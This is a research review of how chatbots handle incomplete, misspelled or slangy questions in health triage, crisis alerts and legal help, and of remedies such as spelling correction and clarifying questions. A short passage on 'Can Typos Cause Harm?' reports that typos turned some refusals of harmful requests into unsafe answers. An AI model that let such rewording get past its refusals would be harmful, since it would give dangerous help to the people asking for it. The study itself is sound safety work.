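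Users caused part of the first loss. More than half of the 30 conversations the researchers read began with incomplete information. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. But the models also mishandled the information they received. In two conversations, the model focused on one term that wasn't central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). Another reply recommended calling Australia's emergency number.

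The models' advice was mixed, so the second loss doesn't just reflect people ignoring good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A doctor who mentions several possibilities would normally make clear which one is the most worrying.

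The models were also poor at assessing urgency. Even with the full scenario, they chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, so perfect communication would have improved participants' choices by only 12 or 13 percentage points.

UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* similarly separates human factors, such as incomplete messages, from model factors, such as inconsistent replies to similar symptoms. The trial's two conversations about a brain bleed show how hard these can be to tell apart. Both people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic sign of this kind of bleed, and GPT-4o sent only that person to emergency care.

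The person whom GPT-4o advised to lie down had left out an important fact, so the pair doesn't cleanly show one question getting opposite answers. The omission doesn't excuse the advice, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency, and the model could have asked how the headache began.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on each scenario hardly matched those of real users. A model playing a patient may mention facts that a real person would leave out.

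The participants were acting, which could affect the results in either direction. They weren't frightened or in pain, and they had a written list of symptoms. But they could answer follow-up questions only from the scenario, whereas a real patient can press on a sore spot to check. The data date from August to October 2024, so the models are about two years old. Newer ones may ask more questions and rank the possibilities better, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with a 2026 model.

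### More favourable results from real users

Some studies of real patients are more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of people who used an AI symptom checker. The study looked at both the care patients intended to seek and the care they later used. Patients became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services.

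Symptom checkers usually ask set questions, so the patient doesn't have to guess which facts matter. When a symptom checker performs well, the result is therefore better evidence for asking questions than for open-ended chat.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 consultations on the website of Symptomate, a public symptom checker, between January and August 2025, when visitors could choose between a questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. This is far more use than any trial has covered, and these people came to the site on their own initiative. But because they picked the version themselves, any difference between the two groups could come from who chose each version. The logs record what people intended to do next, but not whether a doctor would have agreed with the advice.

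### Legal questions from people without a lawyer

A tenant might type "landlord says i gotta be out friday for late rent, can he do that". In most of the United States, a landlord can't force a tenant out without a court order, so the answer depends on whether a court has already issued one. A lawyer would ask about this right away, but a tenant who doesn't know it matters may never mention it.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that legal benchmarks hide this problem. It uses "lawyering" to mean finding and organizing the relevant facts, and "legal reasoning" to mean applying the law to them. Lawyers have already found and organized the facts in the test questions, so a model's score is an upper limit on how well it would serve someone with no lawyer. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one person representing themselves.

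There is good evidence that people without lawyers describe their cases differently. In a survey, US federal judges and court clerks reported that such people often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers wrote claims based on the same facts. The lay people reported the legally relevant details less effectively, and retired judges rated their claims lower overall, with exceptions in both groups.

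The evidence that this makes a model's legal answers worse is much weaker. The paper's own experiment tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. It added a typo to every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed.

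Even the mildest setting has far more typos than an ordinary message, and people don't add scenery to legal questions. The experiment used scenery as an easy test, based on the paper's reasoning that irrelevant details about the dispute itself would distract a model more. That is likely, but the experiment didn't test it. It also didn't test missing facts, false beliefs about the law or questions from real litigants, which are the main parts of the argument. For missing facts, the paper cites general research in which models filled in omitted details without saying so 41.1% of the time.

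The paper also warns that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. The HIVE results suggest how this could happen, since step-by-step thinking helped more with clean questions than with compressed spoken ones.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that models may give people without lawyers more invented law as they improve. This claim rests partly on research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they couldn't answer. That research wasn't about people without lawyers, and models that reason better might also notice missing facts more often.

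### What the ChatGPT Health test found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York tested it two days later (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion. In each of the 960 replies, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

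In half of the cases, the doctors had agreed on a single right answer:

| Right level of care | Cases | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The widely reported figure that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the last row, where 33 of 64 replies recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours. The four cases cover only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

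The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 replies. The two sets together had 33 errors in 192 replies, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general use, because the researchers chose the illnesses rather than sampling them from real conversations.

#### The cost of missing test results

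People at home seldom have laboratory results, so comparing the two versions of each case shows roughly how much a missing fact lowers accuracy. Accuracy was 77.9% with the test results and 54.6% without them.

Most of the difference came from mild illnesses. When a patient had a sore throat and a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health correctly advised staying at home all 16 times. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 replies. That is reasonable advice when the result is unknown, even though the study counts it as an error. For emergencies, under-triage was slightly more common when test results were included, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

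#### A friend's opinion

Some versions included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". When the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of care, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of replies to versions with a remark and 3.3% of replies to versions without one. That is a difference of about 10 replies in 100, which is smaller than the study's odds ratio of 11.7 might suggest.

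The study's summary attributes the effect to family and friends who played down the symptoms. But according to its methods section, the remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Remarks had no significant effect in the cases with a single right answer.

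This is good evidence that another person's opinion can change the advice in borderline cases, but weak evidence that a dismissive remark makes the advice dangerous. Still, a friend's opinion isn't a symptom, so ideally it shouldn't change the recommendation.

### The dispute over the test's format

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, referees raised several objections. One thought that the prompts didn't resemble what a patient would write, and that free-form replies might have been more hedged. The same referee pointed out that there were only four emergency cases, and that the 960 replies were not 960 separate tests because race, sex and barriers to care made little difference to them. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, well-organised descriptions are an easy test, so real messages would probably produce more errors.

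OpenAI made a different objection, reported in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). It said it had designed the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, whereas the study required a verdict after one message. The study's prompts did tell ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

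Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the basic version of all 60 cases on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts. The models either chose one of the four levels by letter or answered freely. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as judges, assigning levels to the free answers.

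| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

For comparison, ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same basic cases and under-triaged one of the four emergencies.

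When the answer was a letter, questions rewritten in the patient's voice got slightly better results than the original wording, so everyday language doesn't seem to be a problem when it contains all the facts. But keeping the facts the same was difficult. A doctor found that eight of the 60 rewrites had changed the content or the urgency, and the researchers replaced them.

The 50% figure is less alarming than it looks. Every free-text reply counted as under-triage was assigned the level "within 24–48 hours", but many of these replies told the patient to be seen the same day, and the scale has no level for that. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, replies typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all the free-text replies, about 60% made the advice depend on something the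 patient would have to check or report, and 37% asked a question.

This supports OpenAI's point that a single forced answer is a poor test of a conversation. But conditional advice works only if the person reads all of it, can do the check and acts on the result. In the Oxford trial, about half of the people who received a relevant suggestion didn't use it. If a reply first recommends a same-day appointment and mentions the emergency department later, the patient could likewise fail to use the later advice.

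Models do not always look worse when they answer in free text. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models chose the emergency department in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to give a letter, and in every run when they could answer freely. The team first attributed the triage failures to the test format instead of the models, but narrowed that claim after the second experiment. If the format can shift results in either direction, there is as much reason to doubt a good score as a bad one.

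Doctors also disagree about the right answer. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the asthma patient to the emergency room. The doctor who reviewed a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro's team considered the less urgent advice appropriate and safe. Most of the 33 errors count as errors only if the asthma patient should go to the emergency room. The ketoacidosis errors are harder to dispute, but there were only five.

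### Newer versions and newer models

ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini when the Mount Sinai team tested it, and OpenAI has since replaced that model. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the rate of incorrect health statements fell by 71% in two months and that the model's answers scored higher than physicians' answers.

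OpenAI began offering Health in ChatGPT to US users on 23 July, one day after a lawsuit sought to block it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). The January figures therefore describe an old version. Mount Sinai's researchers said in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that they planned to test updated versions, but no rerun of their cases on the current product seems to have appeared.

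Other tests suggest that current models miss fewer emergencies, though some miss many more than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 replies each to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. The cases differed from Mount Sinai's, so the drop from 52% to 8% doesn't measure how much ChatGPT has improved.

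### Crisis alerts

When ChatGPT Health detects a risk of suicide, it is supposed to show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. According to an OpenAI disclosure cited by Medical Economics, more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a small failure rate would affect many people.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results. It appeared in only 4 of these 14 cases, and in none of the 160 replies to the other 10. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms and history, but never in 16 attempts when it also included normal blood test results, which don't reduce the risk of suicide.

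The senior author called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's announcement. The banner did appear more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a method than for those who had, but seven scenarios are too few to establish a general pattern. The inconsistency is much clearer, since a split of 16 to 0 can't be chance.

Replies without the banner could still help. In the overdose scenario, every reply recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as one of two suitable answers. But the banner directs the person to someone they can talk to immediately, which could matter a great deal while they wait to see a doctor.

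Chatbots recognise most psychiatric emergencies when the description is complete. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. Across the full set of cases, nearly all their errors were recommendations for more urgent care than necessary. In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but did not recommend emergency care because there was no active suicidal intent, current violence or other standard sign of an emergency.

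A good response must also do more than recognise the urgency. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

#### Slang and misspellings

Someone in crisis may not write a complete description. They might send only "cant do this anymor", or write "unalive", common online slang for suicide or killing. Either message would worry a careful reader. In Weilnhammer's test, by contrast, a language model wrote the messages and included every fact needed for the decision. Their median length was 564 words, more than twenty times the average length of a user message in real health conversations.

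Neither that study nor the Mount Sinai one compared clean messages with misspelled or slang versions. No published test seems to have measured how often a consumer product's crisis alerts fail to appear when a message contains misspellings or slang.

A leading model would very probably understand both examples. The risk is greater if a product uses a separate filter, either a smaller model or a list of phrases, to decide when to show the alert. The chatbots also sometimes under-triaged messages without a standard sign of danger, even when given all the facts. Normal blood test results could stop ChatGPT Health's banner from appearing, so a developer shouldn't assume that spelling makes no difference.

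### Refusals

Models also refuse some requests because the answer could help someone cause harm. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, made small changes to harmful requests, such as typos and rewording, and gave the changed requests to several open models. Some unsafe answers became refusals, and some refusals became unsafe answers. An accidental typo can therefore change whether a model refuses.

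As with other flips, some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The experiment also used harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often a typo causes a model to refuse a legitimate question. Such a refusal would be a problem for someone who mistypes a question about the maximum safe dose of paracetamol, because they might then guess.

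## Correcting the question or asking the user what was meant

Before the model answers a messy question, a product can correct the text, warn the model that the text may contain errors, or ask the user what they meant. For example, "max hydralizine per day?" could mean hydralazine, a blood pressure medicine, or hydroxyzine, an antihistamine prescribed for itching and anxiety.

| Remedy | What the model receives | Added delay and cost | Main risk |
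|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | "max hydralazine per day?" | Almost none | The wrong drug |
| Rewriting by a model | "What is the maximum daily dose of hydralazine?" | One more model call | The wrong drug, or a lost or added fact |
| Warning instruction | The original message and a note that it may contain typos | A few more tokens | Little effect, or a worse answer |
| Showing the correction | The corrected message, which the person also sees | No extra wait | The person doesn't notice a mistake |
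| Follow-up question | The original message and the person's reply | At least one more message | The person gives up or answers wrongly |

### Spelling correction

Traditional spelling correctors use the noisy-channel rule. The "channel" is whatever turned the intended word into the typed one, such as a slip of the finger or a half-remembered name. The corrector chooses the word w that maximises

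P(w) × P(typed text | w)

The first term is how common the word is, and the second is how often people who mean that word type this text. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the person meant w is the product of these two terms divided by P(typed text). The corrector can ignore that divisor because it is the same for every candidate.

"Hydralizine" is one letter away from hydralazine and three away from hydroxyzine. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

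| Intended word | How common the word is | Chance of typing "hydralizine" for it | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydralazine | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 10 million | 91% |
| Hydroxyzine | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.3 in 10 million | 9% |

The corrector changes "hydralizine" to "hydralazine" and is right ten times out of eleven, so about 91 of every 1,000 people who type "hydralizine" get an answer about the wrong medicine. In the United States, a full dose of hydralazine is often 200 mg a day. European regulators limit adults to 100 mg of hydroxyzine a day because higher doses can disturb the heart's rhythm. Someone who takes hydroxyzine could therefore follow an accurate answer about hydralazine and take twice that limit.

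A silent correction also gives the model an ordinary drug name in place of the odd spelling that might have prompted a question about which drug the person meant.

The rest of the message can help identify the drug. If the person mentions itching, and itching is 50 times as common in questions about hydroxyzine as in questions about hydralazine, the odds change from 10 to 1 for hydralazine to 5 to 1 for hydroxyzine. A corrector that processes one word at a time would miss this. But "max hydralizine per day?" contains no such clue, so even a very good corrector has to guess.

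In tests, correctors have produced small gains and sometimes losses. Rule-based correction of French questions recovered less than one point of accuracy, and a Korean grammar corrector made results worse when the error was a wrong letter. Specialist words are a common weakness. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) notes that spelling checkers often flag "agentic", a recent AI term, as a mistake.

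Developers can reduce this problem by training the corrector on the product's own vocabulary. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) does this for an online marketplace, using training typos generated from the product names in its catalogue. A pharmacy could do the same with its list of medicines. The corrector would then be less likely to replace a rare drug name with an everyday word, but it could still confuse hydralazine with hydroxyzine because both would be on the list.

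A reasoning model can use more of the context, but it takes longer, and search users expect results almost at once. *Sandwich Reasoning* (2026) tries to shorten the wait by having the model give a correction first, then reason about it and give a final correction. Each query in its main test contains only one error, which makes these queries easier to correct than many real messages.

### Rewriting by a model

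Besides fixing spelling, a rewriting model can replace "it" with the medicine named two messages earlier, or turn a list of keywords into a sentence. The physicists' assistant in *chATLAS* makes light corrections of this kind, and its developers leave a more aggressive rewriting option off by default.

*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) compares answers before and after a model reworded the question. Rewriting helped when it spelled out a condition or relationship that the answering model had overlooked, but it turned correct answers into wrong ones when it shortened the question so much that a quantity or constraint disappeared. Telling the rewriter to keep the original phrasing and length reduced this harm. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that compressing dictation did damage, and they advise developers of dictation tools to remove as little as possible.

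Rewriting questions doesn't always make a product slower overall. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) tests a system that rewrites questions in several steps, choosing different operations for different questions. It had the lowest average delay of the methods compared, because the clearer questions led to shorter answers. A few questions took much longer than the rest, though, so the average understates the delay for some users.

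In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that first has a model correct the question, then uses the corrected version to write a prompt that guides the answer. They report large gains on arithmetic, common-sense and logic questions, with accuracy close to that on clean text. However, they tested deliberately damaged questions, so ordinary typos would leave less room for improvement.

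#### Rephrasing can make health advice less safe

In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) tested whether rephrasing a question helps recent models judge if a food is safe for someone with a particular health condition. They used 487 questions, 186 of them about unsafe foods. Each model answered directly or rephrased the question first, and was told the person's health condition in both cases.

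| Model | Unsafe foods missed, direct | Unsafe foods missed, rephrased | Safe foods wrongly restricted, direct | Safe foods wrongly restricted, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 65 | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 70 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 30 | 15.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 10 | 23.6% | 19.9% |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 3 | 21.3% | 24.6% |

Rephrasing made three of the models much more lenient. They restricted fewer safe foods but missed many more unsafe ones. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.4%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

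Lost information can't easily explain this, because the model saw both the original question and the rephrased one. The rewording may have shifted the model's attention away from the health condition, but the experiment didn't test for a cause. A developer who adds a rewriting step should therefore count dangerous errors separately, even if the rewrites look faithful.

### Warning the model

Adding a sentence such as "the question may contain typos" is easy, but in the Korean tests of typed and spoken questions it helped little and sometimes lowered scores. These warnings give the model no new information about what the person meant, and they may cause it to treat correct words as possible errors.

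A more specific warning can at least limit what the model changes. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) includes an instruction to correct misspelled words but generally leave numbers alone, even if one number may have accidentally replaced another. In a health product, this would discourage the model from changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" on a guess. But if the person meant 5 mg, leaving the number alone isn't safe either, so the product needs to ask which dose they meant.

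#### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

Other instructions deal with distracting content instead of spelling. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) wrote two fictional epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. Each case had two versions with the same medical facts, one with a well-off patient and one with a poor patient. The patient in the diagnosis case was a banker from Texas in one version and an undocumented Mexican woman in dirty clothes in the other.

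The researchers gave each version to six models ten times, with and without an instruction to think about the answer "after all irrelevant facts are removed".

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 36% | 55% |
| Gap between well-off and poor patient | 45 points | 27 points |
| Correct treatment | 51% | 63% |
| Gap between well-off and poor patient | 25 points | 8 points |

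Gemini 3 Pro never diagnosed epilepsy in the poor patient without the instruction, but did so all ten times with it. For the same patient, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from three correct diagnoses in ten without the instruction to none with it. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

The 480 replies come from only two cases, so the averages could be quite different with other illnesses. Because the poor patients were women and the well-off patients were men, the gap may partly reflect gender. The study also had no neutral instruction for comparison, such as "think carefully", so some of the improvement may have come from prompting the model to think again, not from removing irrelevant facts.

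The experiment didn't test typos or tone. A similar instruction might reduce the effect of a friend's opinion or an anxious style, but the model would have to decide what is irrelevant, and it could ignore a symptom that a patient mentions in passing.

### Showing the user the correction

Search engines have long shown people the corrected query. Google sometimes shows it above the results after the words "Did you mean", and sometimes shows results for the corrected query with a link to search for the original. Voice assistants often repeat an important detail, as in "Timer set for fifteen minutes", which gives someone who said "fifty" a chance to correct it.

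This takes no extra turn when the correction is right, but it works only if people notice when the correction is wrong. In the WhatsApp study, users did not object to nearly two-thirds of the chatbot's unacceptable responses. If people caught one wrong drug name in three, the undetected error rate for "hydralizine" would fall from about 9% to 6%.

"Hydralazine" and "hydroxyzine" look alike, so repeating only the drug's name is a weak check. A reply that begins "For hydralazine, the blood pressure medicine" gives the person a second way to spot a mix-up, since many people know what a pill is for even if they can't spell it. A reply about a child's paracetamol dose can repeat the child's weight. These details should come before the dose, because some people will act on the dose without reading further.

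### When a question is worth asking

The noisy-channel rule picks the most likely word, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. A rule for deciding when to ask the user what they meant has to account for that harm as well as likelihood.

Let p be the probability that the product's best guess is wrong, H the harm if it answers on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and the chance that they give up. Guessing has an expected harm of p × H. If the person's reply always settles the matter, asking costs c. The product should therefore ask when

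p × H > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ H

The chance of guessing the wrong drug for "hydralizine" is about 9%. If answering about the wrong drug is 500 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the product should ask whenever that chance is above 0.2%, so it should ask here. For a misspelled film title, a wrong guess might be only three times as bad as an unnecessary question, which raises the threshold to 33%, so the product should guess if the risk of error is also 9%.

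People don't always answer a clarifying question correctly. If only a share q of replies make the meaning clear, asking has an expected harm of c + (1 − q) × p × H, and the rule becomes q × p × H > c. A question the person can't answer isn't worth asking, however serious the risk. "Is it for blood pressure or for itching?" is therefore better than "Did you mean hydralazine or hydroxyzine?", which the person may not be able to answer.

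The harm from guessing the wrong drug also depends on what the person wants to know. If the right answer is the same for either drug, a wrong guess does no harm and the product doesn't need to ask. This matters most in an emergency. Someone who writes "took 10 hydralizine feel faint" should get urgent medical help whichever drug it was, so the product should say that first and ask about the drug afterwards.

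Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) build this trade-off into a shopping game in *When to Ask, When to Answer*. They credit Paek and Horvitz (2000) with framing the choice in terms of expected benefit. In the game, a customer asks about "that jacket", and the model can name a jacket or ask about a detail such as its brand or position. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them earns 0.9. Since a wrong answer is 2 points worse than a right one, asking such a question raises the expected score when the risk of error is above 5%.

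In BACE, one model drafts both a clarifying question and an answer, and a small trained component chooses which to send. BACE asked the right number of questions more consistently than two common methods that train the whole model. But the simulated customer always answered truthfully, and all mistakes counted equally. In a health product, the hardest part would be estimating p and H for each message, and an overconfident model would ask too rarely.

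### What follow-up questions add

The largest test with real users is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom chatbot. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, either taken from a standard medical interview or chosen by the model. Participants could later report a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's five suggestions.

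The four versions that asked questions were each more accurate than the user-guided one, by 27.57% on average. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer may therefore not need a fixed script, as long as the product asks the user questions.

This result fits the Oxford trial, where many people left out important symptoms. However, only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or misremembered. About 40,000 people enrolled, but fewer than 14,000 completed a conversation. If the longer interviews drove more people away, those who remained may have been easier to diagnose. The study also didn't measure whether people got the right advice about how urgently to seek care.

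#### Choosing the next question

Abbasian and colleagues built a system that uses a database of links between diagnoses and symptoms to choose its questions. It lists up to eight diagnoses that fit the first message, then asks about the symptom that should narrow the list the most. It measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, so eight equally likely diagnoses amount to three bits. A yes-or-no question that splits the eight into two groups of four removes one bit, while one that separates a single diagnosis from the other seven removes only about half a bit on average.

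The researchers tested it on 1,034 cases from 451 simulated patients. Across the whole set, they left about half of the recorded symptoms out of the first messages. The table shows averages over the same five models.

| First diagnosis returned | Direct answer | Rephrased question | After follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right broad category | 79.1% | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Exact name | 3.5% | 4.9% | 66.0% |

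Rephrasing hardly helped because it couldn't supply the hidden symptoms. The jump in exact diagnosis names exaggerates the benefit of asking, though, because the system also gave the answering model the names of the remaining diagnoses, which probably made it easier to match the expected wording. The rise of about 10 points in how often the model gave the right broad category is a more cautious estimate.

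The simulated patients always answered correctly with yes or no. Real people may be unsure, and one wrong answer can remove the right diagnosis from the list. Even a truthful "no" can do this, because the system then rules out every diagnosis linked to that symptom, and many people with an illness lack one of its usual symptoms. A safer version would treat those diagnoses as less likely instead of removing them.

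The number of questions is another drawback. The system asked up to five questions about symptoms. In the food test, it asked about six on average and at most 11. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people valued questions about their own health concerns even when these delayed the answer by several turns. They might be less patient with a shopping assistant that did the same.

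### Why models seldom ask

Models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous, but they rarely ask the user what was meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. When they asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were just given the questions to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

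Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. A developer could add a separate step that checks for ambiguity, but the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A product that asked users to clarify every question with that label would ask far too often.

The models asked users what they meant even less often when given retrieved documents. This is a particular problem when a misspelling causes the search to return pages about the wrong medicine, because those pages make the question look answerable.

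The models in this test, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are now old. Newer ones seem to ask users questions more often, at least on health topics. In the follow-up to the ChatGPT Health study, 37% of free-text replies contained a question.

#### Jais 3's ambiguous misspellings

The developers of Jais 3, a family of open models for Arabic speakers, prepared training data for ambiguous spellings like "hydralizine". One example in *Jais 3* (2026) asks about start-ups in Riyadh and "Duba", which may be a misspelling of Dubai or may mean the Saudi city of Duba. In an Arabic example, one extra letter may have turned "Riyadh" into the word for "sport".

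The team used another model, Gemma 4, to write 12,619 such prompts, half in English and half in Arabic. They include similar place names, abbreviations, technical terms and version numbers. The instructions excluded errors with an obvious correction, such as "teh". Each prompt came with the intended word, the other possible readings, and a label for whether the assistant should ask what the user meant.

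After removing faulty and repeated prompts, the team kept 10,000 and had Gemma answer each one twice, once with written reasoning and once without, producing 20,000 examples. The team told Gemma to assume the most likely meaning when that was safe and to ask when a wrong guess could make the answer unhelpful, which is close to the rule for asking.

The team left all 20,000 examples out of the final training run because the final model no longer showed the weakness, so we can't tell from the data whether such training works. The decision suggests that a model can learn to handle ambiguous misspellings from its other training, though the team gives no score for this in its account of the dataset. A health product also needs a stricter test than whether an answer is "unhelpful", because an answer about the wrong drug can sound helpful, be correct in every detail and still endanger the reader.

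## Training models to tolerate noisy questions

A developer can also train the model itself to answer messy questions well. This adds no step when someone uses the product, but it can make the model less accurate on clean questions or too likely to ignore small differences in wording.

### Fine-tuning on noisy questions

In the simplest method, a developer takes a set of questions with good answers, uses a program to add noise to the questions but not the answers, and fine-tunes the model on the result. If "ibuprofin" and "ibuprofen" lead to the same answer in enough examples, the model should learn to treat them alike. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites research from 2018 in which training on noisy text made earlier language software more robust to noise.

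Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested this with 122,806 instructions and their answers. They added six kinds of noise to the instructions, including misspelling, deleting, replacing or shuffling a quarter of the words. They then trained four models on versions of the data in which none, some or all of the instructions were noisy. The table shows the models' accuracy on a broad general-knowledge exam in which every question was noisy.

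| Model | Trained on clean instructions | Trained on noisy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.4% | 72.8% |

Only the largest Llama model gained more than half a point. Its score on clean questions also rose, from 78.1% to 78.6%. After training on noisy instructions, it still lost 5.8 points when the questions were noisy, compared with 6.7 after training on clean instructions, so the noisy training removed only about one-seventh of the loss.

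The study's maths results are hard to use. Qwen 7B scored about 80% when all the questions were clean, 13% when a quarter were noisy and 45% when all were noisy. More noise shouldn't make a test easier, so the scoring was probably at fault.

#### The 5,131 mutated questions in Jais 3

*Jais 3* used noisy questions to fix an earlier Jais model's trouble with misspellings that form another real word. When native Arabic speakers tested the earlier model, it nearly always understood other misspelled questions. But in a question about the physical benefits of fasting, one wrong letter turned *al-siyam* ("fasting") into *al-sayyad* ("the hunter"), and the model described the benefits of hunting.

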